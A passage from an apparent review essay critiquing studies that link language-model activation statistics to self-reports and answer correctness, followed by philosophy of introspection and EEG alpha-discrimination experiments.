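The "loop" count also measures something different in the essays, where it depends largely on the subject. A roller-coaster essay has 44 "loop" words because roller coasters have loops, while an essay on knitting or road interchanges may need fewer. In a list of self-observations the subject is always the same, so repetition could explain more of the variation. The common-cause account therefore also predicts a much weaker correlation in the essays, and the descriptive control cannot distinguish it from Dadfar's interpretation.

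Dadfar's Qwen results answer the length objection better. The per-token correction nearly eliminated the correlations for common words but hardly affected those for "mirror" and "expand". If length still strongly influenced the corrected figure, the correlation for "the" should have remained strong too. Repetition remains a possible explanation, because Qwen used "mirror" words 71 times per run on average. A list with that many uses of "mirror" and "reflect" may well contain many near-identical observations, and a lasting change in the average norm would add to low-frequency power. One could test this by measuring each run's repetitiveness by how much a compression program shrinks it, and then controlling for that measure.

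### What the control words show

None of Dadfar's ten common words describes an inner state, yet 16 of their 50 correlations with activation statistics had p-values below 0.05. Activation statistics and counts of ordinary words must therefore share causes, and text length is the obvious one for uncorrected spectral power.

The important control word for autocorrelation is "pull", the prompt's own term for an observation. Dadfar discounts it for that reason, but the same fact makes it a useful control, because its count reflects how the list unfolds. That count predicts the autocorrelation almost as well as the count of the supposedly introspective word does.

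A partial correlation estimates how much of the relationship between "loop" and autocorrelation would remain among runs with the same number of "pull" words. Write L for the "loop" count, A for autocorrelation and P for the "pull" count:

$$r_{LA\cdot P} = \frac{r_{LA} - r_{LP}\,r_{AP}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{LP}^2)(1-r_{AP}^2)}}$$

Dadfar gives two of the three correlations needed, 0.44 for loop and autocorrelation and 0.40 for pull and autocorrelation. He does not report how closely the two word counts correlate with each other. If that correlation were 0.7, a purely hypothetical value, the result would be

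$$\frac{0.44 - 0.7 \times 0.40}{\sqrt{(1-0.49)(1-0.16)}} \approx 0.24$$

The answer depends heavily on the missing value:

| Assumed correlation between "loop" and "pull" counts | Partial correlation of "loop" with autocorrelation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

Anyone with the word counts for the 50 runs could replace the assumption with the real figure in a few minutes.

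The same method suggests that length alone does not fully explain the "loop" result. The count of "the" should be a good proxy for length, and its correlation with autocorrelation was below 0.32. If "loop" and "the" counts correlated at 0.5, the partial correlation for "loop" would still be at least 0.34. Repetition, or some other aspect of how the list develops, is therefore a more promising explanation than length.

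### Comparing self-examination with description

The standard test of whether two correlations from separate samples differ uses Fisher's transformation, which makes their errors approximately normal:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{50-3}+\frac{1}{25-3}} \approx 0.258$$

SE is the standard error of the difference between the transformed values, for 50 self-examination runs and 25 descriptive texts. For "loop", the correlations of 0.44 and 0.05 become 0.472 and 0.050. The difference of 0.422 is 1.63 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.10.

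| Pair | Difference in z | Standard errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| loop and autocorrelation | 0.42 | 1.63 | 0.10 |
| mirror and low-frequency power | 0.82 | 3.16 | 0.002 |
| expand and low-frequency power | 0.80 | 3.11 | 0.002 |
| resonance and maximum norm | 0.44 | 1.71 | 0.09 |

Dadfar argues that the descriptive result for "loop" is convincingly null, because 25 texts give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.53 and the observed correlation is far lower. But a true value of 0.44 would reach significance in only about 60% of samples this small, so the result is weak evidence against a correlation of that size. The 95% interval for self-examination, 0.18 to 0.64, also overlaps widely with the interval for the descriptive texts. An experimenter would need about 90 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between correlations of 0.44 and 0.05.

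Even these figures make Dadfar's results look somewhat stronger than they are, because each set of 25 texts covers only a few subjects. Two essays about roller coasters probably resemble each other more than either resembles an essay about knitting, so the 25 texts hold less independent information than the formula assumes.

The result for "expand" is also less reliable than its p-value suggests. Removing outliers lowered its correlation in self-examination from 0.58 to 0.38, and comparing only the rank order of the runs gave 0.30. The same checks gave 0.54 and 0.57 for "mirror". "Mirror" therefore has the best evidence of a real difference between the two conditions, though the numbered format could still be the cause.

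### Why steering could raise both "shimmer" and variability

In Dadfar's paired runs, steering could have made the norms more variable whatever it did to the number of "shimmer" words. Adding a vector **v** to an activation **h** changes its length according to

$$\lVert \mathbf{h}+\mathbf{v}\rVert^2 = \lVert \mathbf{h}\rVert^2 + 2\,\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v} + \lVert \mathbf{v}\rVert^2$$

The middle term depends on the angle between the two vectors. Suppose two activations both have length 3, and we add a steering vector of length 2.5 to each. If the first is perpendicular to the steering vector and the second is at 60 degrees to it, their new lengths are 3.9 and 4.8. The norms were equal before steering and now differ by almost a quarter, even though the model's earlier computation did not change.

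Dadfar steered Llama at layer 5 and measured its activations at the same layer. If he recorded them after adding the vector, this arithmetic applies directly. If he recorded them before adding it, steering could have changed the norms only by changing the text, because an addition at layer 5 affects only higher layers. In either case, the norms at layer 5 don't independently measure a process that the model then describes.

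Steering may also have affected the vocabulary more directly, by pushing the model towards words for faint light. Dadfar extracted the steering direction from the word "glint", which is close in meaning to the "shimmer" family. Comparing the same word in two contexts should cancel most of its ordinary meaning, but two of the steered passages he prints contain "Glint" itself, and one of these also has "Glimmer". If steering had a stronger effect in some runs, those runs could have both more of these words and more uneven norms, which would explain the correlation across pairs.

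Steering with random vectors of the same length would help separate the two effects. If some of them made the norms just as variable without producing "shimmer" words, variability alone could not explain the vocabulary.

### A test within each run

A model can base a report only on what has already happened, but Dadfar computes the autocorrelation over the whole run. If a model first writes "loop" at token 300 of 2,000, 85% of the norms in the calculation come after the word. The word may even help cause the autocorrelation it supposedly describes, because once "loop" is in the text, the model is more likely to write it again and may go on to produce more repetitive observations. In his forum comment, Dadfar writes that autocorrelation is high "when" Llama uses the word, but a figure for the whole run cannot show whether it was high at that point.

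The within-run analysis that Dadfar proposes would measure activations before the relevant word appears if each window of text ended just before a "loop" word. The common-cause objection would still apply, because the text before "loop" may be unusually repetitive. Each window should therefore be compared with another from the same run that is equally repetitive but has no "loop" word soon after it. One could measure repetition by the share of four-token sequences that have already appeared in the run. The two windows should also come from similar positions in the run, in case the norms drift.

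The test should use only the first "loop" word in each run, since the model might copy later ones from its own text. This leaves at most 50 pairs of windows. With 100-token windows, the average difference across 50 pairs would have an error of about 0.02, so the test could reliably detect a difference of about 0.06. If "loop" words track the autocorrelation of the norms, the windows before them should have higher autocorrelation than their partners. If repetition explains the correlation, that difference should disappear after matching.

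The moments just before the text begins to repeat would be especially informative. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) compared 50 looping outputs of reasoning models with 50 others and found abnormal attention at the onset of repetition. In loops of repeated self-reflection, attention shifted suddenly towards certain tokens before the repetition began. If instruction-tuned models behave similarly, a loop may form inside the model shortly before a reader could see it in the text. A "loop" word written during that period would be much harder to attribute to repetition in the text.

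The same analysis should also cover numbered lists on other subjects, such as knitting, that are about as repetitive as the self-examination runs. If "loop" words follow high autocorrelation there too, the link does not depend on self-examination.

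## Statistics as signs for an outside observer

A doctor can infer an infection from a thermometer reading whether or not the patient feels feverish. On this view, an observer with a recording of a model's activations may similarly be able to use their statistics to infer what the model is doing, even if the model has no access to those statistics. To test this, a researcher can ignore the model's self-reports and look for a statistic that differs reliably between the situations the observer wants to tell apart.

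### Five ways of running GPT-2

Ugail and Howard ran GPT-2-medium under five conditions, with 15 runs in each:

- In the reasoning condition, prompts asked for a proof, a plan or an explanation, such as why the sum of two odd numbers is always even.
- In the repetition condition, prompts told the model to keep repeating a word or phrase.
- Noisy sampling used the reasoning prompts at a high temperature (2.5 instead of 1.0).
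- Head pruning removed 12 of the 16 attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention part, from each of the top four layers.
- Weight noise added small random numbers to the weights of the same four layers.

They combined the Hurst exponent H and metastability M into one index. First they converted H into a score that peaks at 0.7, a value typical of waking brain activity:

$$H_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left[-\frac{(H-0.7)^2}{2\times 0.15^2}\right]$$

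They then standardized this score and M across all 75 runs, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and averaged the two. An index of zero is therefore the average for this experiment, and values from an experiment with other conditions would not be comparable with these.

| Condition | H | Score for H | M | Index (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.721 | 0.986 | 0.041 | 0.411 ± 0.077 |
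| Weight noise | 0.717 | 0.979 | 0.040 | 0.191 ± 0.078 |
| Head pruning | 0.722 | 0.987 | 0.039 | 0.167 ± 0.088 |
| Noisy sampling | 0.691 | 0.942 | 0.040 | −0.194 ± 0.063 |
| Repetition | 0.672 | 0.891 | 0.039 | −0.575 ± 0.098 |

Reasoning scores highest on the index and repetition lowest, but the raw differences are small. Average metastability varied by only 0.002 across the conditions and stayed close to the value for independent random phases. Standardizing can turn a tiny difference into a large one if the runs within each condition vary even less. Ugail and Howard acknowledge this and recommend reporting the spread of each component.

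Repetition scored low on H mainly because its runs differed so much from one another. If every run had the average exponent of 0.672, the score would be 0.98. The actual average score of 0.891 is possible only if the exponents of individual runs were typically at least 0.07 away from 0.7. Perhaps different repeated phrases produce different rhythms. This variation would make a single run hard to classify from its exponent.

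### The tests and the table disagree

The significance tests in the paper do not match its table. For reasoning against repetition, the table implies

$$t = \frac{0.411-(-0.575)}{\sqrt{0.077^2+0.098^2}} \approx 7.9$$

whereas the text reports t = 2.48, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For all five conditions together, the text reports F = 3.75 and the table implies about 22.6. If the table is right, the index separates the conditions much better than Ugail and Howard claim.

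The interquartile ranges reported for individual runs fit the table's standard errors, which suggests that the mistake is in the tests. But the definition of the index suggests that the mistake is in the table. The index is the average of two standardized scores, so its variance is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between them. The table implies a variance of about 0.21 across the 75 runs, which would require ρ to be about −0.57, yet the two scores tend to rise together across the condition averages. Checking the 75 individual values could resolve the conflict.

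### What the index responded to

Ugail and Howard damaged layers 20 to 23 but recorded layers 1, 4, 7 and 10. A layer can affect lower layers only through the tokens the model samples, so any effect of the damage on the index must come from the changed text. In the two lowest recorded layers, the pruned model scored higher than the intact one (0.444 against 0.196), and Ugail and Howard suggest that the altered text is the likely reason.

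Ugail's team seems to have seen similar reversals in other tests. According to a University of Bradford statement republished by WNY Chamber, a Yorkshire business group, a "consciousness-style" score for GPT-2 sometimes rose after the researchers damaged the model, although its output clearly got worse. The university said the score depended more on how the researchers ran the model than on the model itself.

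The five conditions also differ in ways unrelated to reasoning. Ugail and Howard list vocabulary variety, the periodicity of the text and output entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. They propose control conditions with matched entropy. They also drew the prompts for each condition from a set of ten, with replacement, so some of the 15 runs share a prompt and are not fully independent.

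They also don't show that the index is related to how well the model performs a task. "Reasoning" describes what the prompt asked for, and GPT-2-medium may have answered with nonsense. An observer could also tell a page of "hello" from an attempted proof by reading the text. A sign is more useful if it indicates something hard to see in the text, such as whether a long solution is correct.

### Step size and correct answers

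Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, tried to predict correct answers from a statistic they call StALT, the spatiotemporal amplitude of latent transition. At each token t and layer l, they measure how far the activation vector has moved since the previous token and how much the layer has just changed it:

$$a_{t,l} = \lVert \mathbf{h}_t^l - \mathbf{h}_{t-1}^l\rVert, \qquad b_{t,l} = \lVert \mathbf{h}_t^l - \mathbf{h}_t^{l-1}\rVert$$

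For each token, StALT averages the first quantity over the layers, giving more weight to layers that change the vector more. It then averages the results over all tokens after the first:

$$\text{StALT} = \operatorname*{mean}_{t \ge 2}\left[\frac{\sum_{l} e^{b_{t,l}}\,a_{t,l}}{\sum_{l} e^{b_{t,l}}}\right]$$

Suppose a model has two layers, which change the vector by 3 and 5 at one token. Since the previous token, the vectors at those layers have moved by 10 and 20. The weights are 0.12 and 0.88, so the token contributes 18.8. In real models, the weighting can be far more uneven. When Furuya and Tanimura gave all the weight to the single layer with the largest change, the results for Qwen3 stayed the same to four decimal places. For the Qwen3 models, StALT is effectively the average step length at whichever layer changes the vector most.

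The StALT experiments used five models trained to reason at length (three sizes of Qwen3, SmolLM3-3B and gpt-oss-20b) and two without such training. The questions came from GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH-500 (competition mathematics), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects). The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct run scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

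The three simpler predictors used for comparison were low average entropy, high average probability of the most likely token, and a low token count. The table averages results across the three Qwen3 models.

| Questions | StALT | Entropy | Maximum probability | Token count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| MATH-500 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
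| MMLU-Pro, science and mathematics | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| MMLU-Pro, other subjects | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

StALT did better than both output measures for every Qwen3 model on the first four sets of questions. On the other subjects, which include law and history, it did no better than either. Its advantage over token count was much smaller and disappeared outside the Qwen3 family. For SmolLM3 and gpt-oss, token count did better than StALT on all five sets. The largest gap was 0.73 to 0.53, for gpt-oss on the science and mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro. For the two models without reasoning training, StALT scored between 0.41 and 0.59.

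StALT carries some information about correctness that a coarse measure of length does not, at least in Qwen3-4B. Furuya and Tanimura grouped that model's runs on MATH-500 by length and found that StALT still predicted correctness within the groups.

They also conclude that the signal lies mainly in the size of the steps, because the cosine similarity between successive vectors scored poorly, often below 0.5. But an AUROC far below 0.5 is informative. On GSM8K, the cosine measure scored between 0.16 and 0.19 for the three Qwen3 models, which means that when a correct run was compared with an incorrect one, the correct run's successive activations pointed in less similar directions more than 80% of the time. With its sign reversed, the measure scores 0.81 to 0.84, about the same as StALT, so an observer could have used direction as effectively as step size on this benchmark.

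### The same reading under different conditions

Furuya and Tanimura then compared StALT in Qwen3-4B with thinking mode off and on. Thinking mode raised accuracy on both mathematics problems with whole-number answers and GPQA-Diamond, but StALT rose on the mathematics problems and fell on GPQA-Diamond.

Supplying a worked solution in the prompt also made answers more accurate, but it lowered StALT in both correct and incorrect runs. Training the model on the solutions had a similar effect. Furuya and Tanimura infer that StALT reflects reasoning inside the model, which has less to work out when given the solution. They explain the GPQA result differently, suggesting that thinking mode adds many tokens devoted to recalling facts, which dilute the average. Both explanations are plausible, but together they allow StALT to rise or fall when a model reasons more.

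Among runs made under the same conditions, a higher StALT indicates a better chance of a correct answer. But changing the prompt or training can improve the answers while lowering StALT, so a threshold that an observer sets under one condition may fail under another.

### Movement over a whole solution

An earlier set of predictors tracks activations over longer stretches of text. *Tracing the Traces* (Vilas, Yousefi et al., 2025) divides each reasoning text into 500-token segments, averages the activations within each segment, and computes three statistics from the averages: net change, the distance between the first and last segments divided by the number of segments; cumulative change, the sum of the distances between consecutive segments; and aligned change, the average cosine similarity between each segment-to-segment step and the overall displacement.

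Vilas and colleagues tested three reasoning models on GPQA-Diamond, 30 problems from a mathematics competition, and 180 route-planning problems. The mean AUROCs were 0.71 for net change, 0.74 for cumulative change (with lower values predicting success) and 0.73 for aligned change. Entropy scored 0.44, and the gap between the two highest token scores scored 0.59. However, they measured entropy and this gap only at the token after a closing "Final Answer:" prompt. By then the model may have settled on an answer and be confident in it even if it is wrong. Furuya and Tanimura's comparison is fairer to entropy because it averages over the whole run.

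Vilas and colleagues also used their figures to choose between answers. They sampled answers one at a time and accepted the first whose figure passed a threshold. If none of five passed, they took a majority vote. Compared with always taking a majority vote of five, this saved 48% of the tokens on average and raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. In another test, they started five solutions, used the figures to choose one after 2,000 tokens and abandoned the rest. This saved 61% of the tokens with no loss of average accuracy.

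More cumulative change predicts failure, while larger steps between tokens, which StALT measures, predict success. Both can be true because a long failed solution can cover a large total distance in small steps. Averaging over 500 tokens also removes most of the token-to-token movement that StALT measures.

### Correcting for length

All three of Vilas and colleagues' measures depend on length for purely arithmetical reasons. Suppose the segment averages move in m steps of equal size s, in random and unrelated directions. The total movement is then ms, the distance from start to end is s√m, and the cosine similarity between each step and the overall displacement is 1/√m.

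| | 4 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative change | 4s | 16s |
| Net change per segment | 0.40s | 0.24s |
| Aligned change | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The longer solution looks worse on every measure even though it wanders in the same way. If a model writes more when it is failing, all three figures will predict failure partly because they measure length. Vilas and colleagues found that choosing the shortest of five answers was slightly less accurate than a majority vote, so length is a poor way to choose between answers to the same problem. But an AUROC that pools runs from different problems can also be higher because hard problems produce longer solutions.

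In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) show how much a length correction can matter. They measured directness, the distance between a trajectory's endpoints divided by the length of the path between them. They estimated each problem's difficulty from the success rates of 32 models, then correlated difficulty with directness before and after removing the part of directness that length predicts.

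For six reasoning models on programming problems, the median correlation between problem difficulty and the straightness of the activation path was −0.73 before correcting for length and +0.41 after. Matched models without reasoning training had a corrected median of −0.04, so the positive correlation might reflect reasoning training. The contrast between the two groups was weaker in other domains. In mathematics, the corrected medians were +0.05 for reasoning models and −0.11 for the others, and on logic puzzles both groups had a positive correlation of about 0.25.

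Models get easy problems right more often, so the raw result agrees with Vilas and colleagues' finding that correct solutions take a more direct path. Their result might shrink or even change sign under the same correction. The formula for net change already divides by the number of segments, but this overcorrects in the random-walk example, where distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps.

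### Signs and used variables

A sign is a quantity that an observer can use to infer something else. A used variable is a quantity that some later part of the process depends on. Body temperature is both, because a doctor can use it to infer an infection and it affects chemical reactions in the body. The height of the mercury in a thermometer is only a sign, since heating the thermometer raises the mercury without making the patient ill.

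An activation statistic can predict correctness well and still add nothing to what an observer could learn from the output probabilities. Suppose a model is confident in 50 runs and gets 40 of them right, and is hesitant in another 50 and gets 20 right. The statistic is high in 45 of the confident runs and 5 of the hesitant ones, and within each group it has no relation to correctness. On average, 38 of the 50 runs with a high value will be correct (76%), compared with 22 of the 50 with a low value (44%), so the statistic is useful to an observer who has nothing else. But an observer who already knows from the output probabilities that a run is confident will put its chance of being correct at 80%, whether the statistic is high or low.

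StALT's higher scores on mathematics and science suggest that it carries information that average entropy lacks. But average entropy is a coarse summary of the output probabilities. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) proves that even the full sequence of entropies over a model's possible answers does not determine how the probabilities of those answers changed. For example, a model that gives 90% to the right answer and 10% to a wrong one has the same entropy as a model with those probabilities reversed. Outperforming average entropy is therefore much easier than outperforming everything an observer could extract from the output.

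A stronger test would first train a predictor on the text, its length and the full token probabilities, then check whether adding the statistic improves predictions on new questions. It also needs to be clear where a score's information comes from. For example, *Beyond Scalars* (2026) describes a rival method, a "kinetic energy" score that combines the speed and curvature of the trajectory with output entropy. If this score predicts correctness, some of its predictive power may come from the entropy.

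Even a statistic that passed this test might play no part in the computation. Successful reasoning could involve frequent switches between operations, which would produce large steps between successive activations. StALT would then indicate successful reasoning even if nothing in the model responded to the average step length. Furuya and Tanimura's experiments do not rule this out. They changed the prompt, the mode or the training and observed the effect on StALT, but they did not change StALT itself to see whether the answers changed.

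An engineer who only wants to stop unpromising runs early can ignore this distinction. It matters to a developer who trains a model to produce higher StALT values, because the training might increase the steps between activations without improving the reasoning. Furuya and Tanimura warn against optimizing such statistics without independent checks on the reasoning, and recommend StALT for analysing models rather than deciding whether to deploy them.

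## Whether introspection reaches physical states or only thoughts

If introspection reaches only thoughts, beliefs and degrees of uncertainty, a model that correctly reports the autocorrelation of its activations must have obtained it some other way.

### Thoughts as the objects of self-knowledge

One version of this view divides an introspective state into a subject, an attitude and a concept. In "I doubt that the shop is open", the subject is "I", the attitude is doubt, and the concept is that the shop is open. The thinker must assemble the state from a thought occurring at the time, so reciting a memorized sentence about oneself doesn't count. A thinker can also think "I suspect that my autocorrelation is high", but introspection reveals only the suspicion, and the thinker would have to measure the autocorrelation to find out whether it is high.

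In *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018), Alex Byrne explains how people know what they believe without assuming that they look inward. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you think about the weather. Byrne expresses this as a rule: if p, believe that you believe that p. Anyone who follows the rule gets a true belief about themselves, because following it requires taking p to be true, which is the same as believing p. The rule works even for someone who is wrong about the weather. No similar rule works for firing rates or autocorrelation, because taking one's neural activity to be regular does not make it regular.

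Peter Carruthers, in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), argues that people work out their own beliefs with the same faculty they use to understand others. This faculty relies on sensory evidence, including their own behaviour, mental images and inner speech. His account would explain why people sometimes confidently misreport the causes of their actions. It also makes the boundary between thoughts and brain states less sharp than it is for Byrne. Someone who concludes from their inner speech that they are anxious could also conclude that a certain brain rhythm is present, if they knew that the rhythm goes with anxiety. Both conclusions would be interpretations, though the second would need more theory.

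### Churchland's case for introspecting brain states

Paul Churchland argued in *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States* (1985) that people could learn to introspect their brain states in neuroscientific terms. He was replying to Thomas Nagel, who reasoned that mental states must differ from brain states because we can know only the former by introspection. Churchland objected that this argument assumes its conclusion. If mental states are brain states, people have been introspecting brain states without realizing it.

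Churchland uses examples from perception to show that people could come to recognize their own physical states. The note A above middle C is an oscillation in air pressure at 440 hertz, and a listener who knows this can learn to report pitch in hertz. Likewise, someone who can feel that the air is about 70°F can learn to feel that its molecules have an average kinetic energy of about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Training can also reveal new detail. A conductor hears separate chords where a child hears one seamless sound, and a wine taster who knows some chemistry can pick out tannin and glycol.

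Churchland thinks people learn to tell their inner states apart in much the same way, using the psychological vocabulary of their language. With the vocabulary of a mature neuroscience, they could report dopamine levels, the spiking frequencies of neural pathways, and resonances in a layer of the visual cortex.

A spiking frequency is a summary statistic, because it counts spikes over a period and ignores when each one occurs. If Churchland's argument works, it could therefore apply to autocorrelation too. People also perceive a statistical property of a series when they hear pitch. A 440-hertz tone repeats every 2.3 milliseconds, and hearing its pitch means responding to that repetition, which can't be detected from a single value of the air pressure. But people can do this only because their auditory system extracts the repetition.

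Churchland's boldest example is Mary, a neuroscientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson, who has lived in a black-and-white room and knows everything about how vision physically works. Churchland suggests that when she first has a sensation of red, she might identify it by introspection as a spiking frequency of 90 hertz. He compares her to a musician who reads the name of an unfamiliar chord, imagines its sound, and picks it out from three or four chords. Mary would have to recognize a state she has never been in before, which takes more than swapping the word "red" for a number.

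### What the argument requires

*The Introspectibility of Brain States as Such* (Mandik, 2006) takes two conditions for perceiving a property from Churchland's theory of perception. A sensation must carry information about the property, meaning that under normal conditions it occurs only when the property is present. The person must also respond to the sensation by automatically judging, without inference, that the property is present. Mandik imagines two friends watching a man in a gorilla suit. One, a special-effects expert, sees a man in a suit, while the other believes the expert but still sees a gorilla. Similarly, someone could know that their sensations are brain states and still be unable to introspect them as brain states.

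Many philosophers hold that experience is transparent. When they introspect an experience of a blue square, they find only blueness and squareness, which the experience represents the square as having. Mandik distinguishes between content and vehicle, the state that carries the content. If you remember at 3 p.m. a joke you heard at 2 p.m., then 2 p.m. belongs to the memory's content and 3 p.m. to its vehicle. Firing rates and the autocorrelation of activations are properties of vehicles. If transparency is right, no amount of training would make them accessible to introspection.

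Mandik replies that a mercury thermometer relabelled in millimetres instead of degrees would indicate the height of its own mercury. He sees no reason why people couldn't likewise learn to interpret their sensations as information about the sensations themselves. He suggests that transparency seems obvious because children learn to make judgements about objects long before they learn to make them about sensations.

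The thermometer also shows the limits of relabelling. The new scale works because it measures a property that changes the height of the mercury. A scale for the thickness of the glass would be useless, because the mercury doesn't rise when the glass is thicker. New concepts can therefore give people access only to properties that already affect their responses. Churchland makes the same point when he writes of distinctions within the "discriminatory reach" of our perceptual systems. His argument leaves open which brain states have such an effect, and experiments would have to settle that.

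In a reply, *Churchland on Reduction, Qualia, and Introspection* (1985), Sydney Shoemaker grants that people might learn to make such reports in a "quasi-introspective" way, but doubts that they would have genuine introspective awareness of the brain states. *Introspecting brain* goes further and rejects the analogy between introspection and perception. One way to develop Shoemaker's doubt is to imagine a trained person who says "90 hertz" on seeing red, but is aware only of the red and gets the number from a textbook. If the true figure is 70, they will still say "90 hertz" just as confidently.

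Churchland could answer that a person who feels the temperature of a room can also be wrong about the number of joules. This answer is good only if the sensation of red is the neural activity, since detecting one is then detecting the other. If the activity merely tends to accompany the sensation, the report will be wrong whenever one occurs without the other.

### Telling when alpha is present

Experiments on the alpha rhythm come closest to testing Churchland's prediction. Alpha is an oscillation in the EEG at about 8 to 12 cycles per second, usually strongest when a person is relaxed with their eyes closed. In the late 1950s, Joe Kamiya began studying whether people can tell when they are producing it. Neurofeedback, which shows people their own brain activity so that they can learn to change it, grew out of this work. Kamiya (2011) recalls in *The First Communications About Operant Conditioning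 of the EEG* that it began as a way to study how EEG activity relates to subjective experience.

In Kamiya's procedure, a bell rang when alpha was either high or low, the subject guessed which, and the experimenter said whether the guess was right. Kamiya reported in 1968 that his first subject was right about 50% of the time on the first day, 65% on the second, 85% on the third, and on every trial on the fourth.

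Larger groups have learned much more slowly. Frederick, Heim and Dunn (2019), in *Self-Prompted Discrimination and Operant Control of EEG Alpha*, compare their results with two of Frederick's earlier studies, in which guessing would give 50% correct. In the first, the 40 most successful of 106 participants averaged just under 57% in their tenth session. In the second, 17 participants never averaged more than 55% in any of seven sessions. But participants in that study who had first learned to control their alpha averaged 81%. They may have become better at detecting it or known what they had just done to change it.

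The 2019 experiment let 29 participants choose when to answer. A voice asked for high or low alpha, and they pressed a button when they thought they were in that state. An answer was correct if alpha was above its median over the previous minute when the voice had asked for high, or below it when the voice had asked for low. The average score rose from 50.8% in the first session to 56.4% in the third.

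Many sessions scored significantly below 50%. After each correct answer the voice asked for the opposite state, and alpha took about 3.5 seconds on average to cross the median. For the last 13 participants, the software therefore recorded alpha between answers as well. Alpha was in the requested state only 44.0% of the time. When Frederick and colleagues used each session's own percentage as the chance level, 19 of 31 sessions were significantly above chance, compared with nine when they used 50%. They conclude that the participants were aware of more than their own efforts to change alpha.

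However, 44% is probably too low a chance level. Each answer comes at the end of a trial, when alpha has had the most time to change to the requested state. Suppose that after a correct answer, alpha is never in the requested state for the first 3.5 seconds and is then in it half the time. The software ignores the first two seconds, so in a ten-second trial alpha would be in the requested state for about 41% of the recorded time. But a person who pressed the button after ten seconds without being aware of alpha would be right 50% of the time.

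Other results make the effect harder to dismiss. In successful sessions, accuracy did not depend on how long participants took to answer. Accuracy was significantly above even 50% in nine of the 31 sessions, while chance would produce one or two such sessions. Those nine averaged 60.9%, although alpha was in the requested state only 48.8% of the time. Some people can apparently tell something about their alpha, but far less reliably than Kamiya's first subject.

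Frederick and colleagues also looked at how strong alpha was when people answered. Correct "low" answers were more common in the lowest tenth of amplitudes than in the tenth just below the median, and correct "high" answers were likewise more common in the highest tenth than in the tenth just above the median. We would expect this if people were sensing alpha, since strong stimuli are easier to detect than weak ones. The errors did not fit this pattern, because people were about as likely to call alpha high when it was very low as when it was slightly below the median.

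### Detecting the signal, its cause or an accompanying state

People could be right about their alpha without detecting it. Alpha depends heavily on vision and eye movements, and even trying to see in complete darkness can reduce it. So a person who notices that they have stopped trying to see could guess that their alpha is high. They could also go by how relaxed they feel. Frederick's participants had received a description of what high and low alpha feel like, so they knew which experiences to look for.

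Three kinds of report are easy to confuse:

| What the person detects | Example for alpha | What should change the report |
|---|---|---|
| The signal | The rhythm, or an effect that only the rhythm has | Changing alpha while eye movements and relaxation stay the same |
| Its cause | No longer trying to see | Changing the effort to see, even if alpha doesn't follow |
| An accompanying state | Feeling relaxed | Changing relaxation, even if alpha stays the same |

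None of Frederick's experiments separates the three. The preference for extreme amplitudes would also appear if people were detecting relaxation and very high alpha went with very deep relaxation. *Interactions Between Discrimination and Control of EEG Alpha* (Frederick, Dunn and Collura, 2015) reports changes in trial timing which suggest that participants were controlling their EEG during successful sessions. If so, they could have answered partly from knowing what they were doing to control it.

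The passage of time is another possible cue. In *Alpha power increases spontaneously during a neurofeedback session*, alpha rose in the same way whether people received genuine feedback, received sham feedback or just watched a screen. It even rose in *Non-specific increase in alpha power during a neurofeedback session targeting its downregulation*, where the training was meant to lower it. In an experiment with a fixed threshold, someone could do well by guessing "low" early in the session and "high" later. The 2019 experiment largely avoids this problem because it compares alpha with its level in the previous minute.

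### Trained reports matched to brain recordings

Other researchers have asked people to describe their experience and then looked for brain signals that match the descriptions. In *Guiding the Study of Brain Dynamics by Using First-Person Data* (2002), Lutz, Lachaux and colleagues trained four people to describe their state of mind during a visual task. The participants looked at a pattern of dots and pressed a button when they saw a three-dimensional shape appear in it. After each trial, they said how ready they had been. The researchers grouped the trials by these descriptions, from steady readiness to being caught unprepared, and analysed the EEG of each group separately.

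Before the shape appeared, the synchrony between frontal electrodes differed with how ready people said they had been, including in gamma activity (fast oscillations above about 30 cycles per second). These patterns were stable over several recordings. The descriptions also matched behaviour. One participant took about 300 milliseconds to respond when steadily ready and about 600 when unprepared. The reports therefore carried information about the brain signal that averaging all the trials together would have removed. But the participants were describing their attention. Nobody asked them to judge the synchrony, and nothing in the results suggests they could have done so except through their attention.

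In *Real-Time fMRI Links Subjective Experience with Brain Activity During Focused Attention*, Garrison, Scheinost and colleagues (2013) showed people a graph of activity in their posterior cingulate cortex, a region that tends to be more active when the mind wanders. Both experienced meditators and non-meditators said the graph matched their sense of being focused or distracted. When asked to lower the graph, only the meditators significantly reduced the activity. The results held up in a separate group of meditators who did not know in advance how the graph should relate to their experience.

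That second group makes it less likely that people were merely agreeing with what the researchers expected. But everyone could see the graph, so they were comparing a visible line with their experience. A stricter test would hide the graph and ask people whether the activity was high or low, as Kamiya did with alpha. Even if they answered correctly, they might be noticing mind-wandering and inferring the activity from it. In a related paper, *Effortless Awareness* (2013), Garrison's team found that meditators associated low activity with concentration and a lack of effort, and high activity with distraction and attempts at control. People could describe their experience in these ways without knowing that the region exists.

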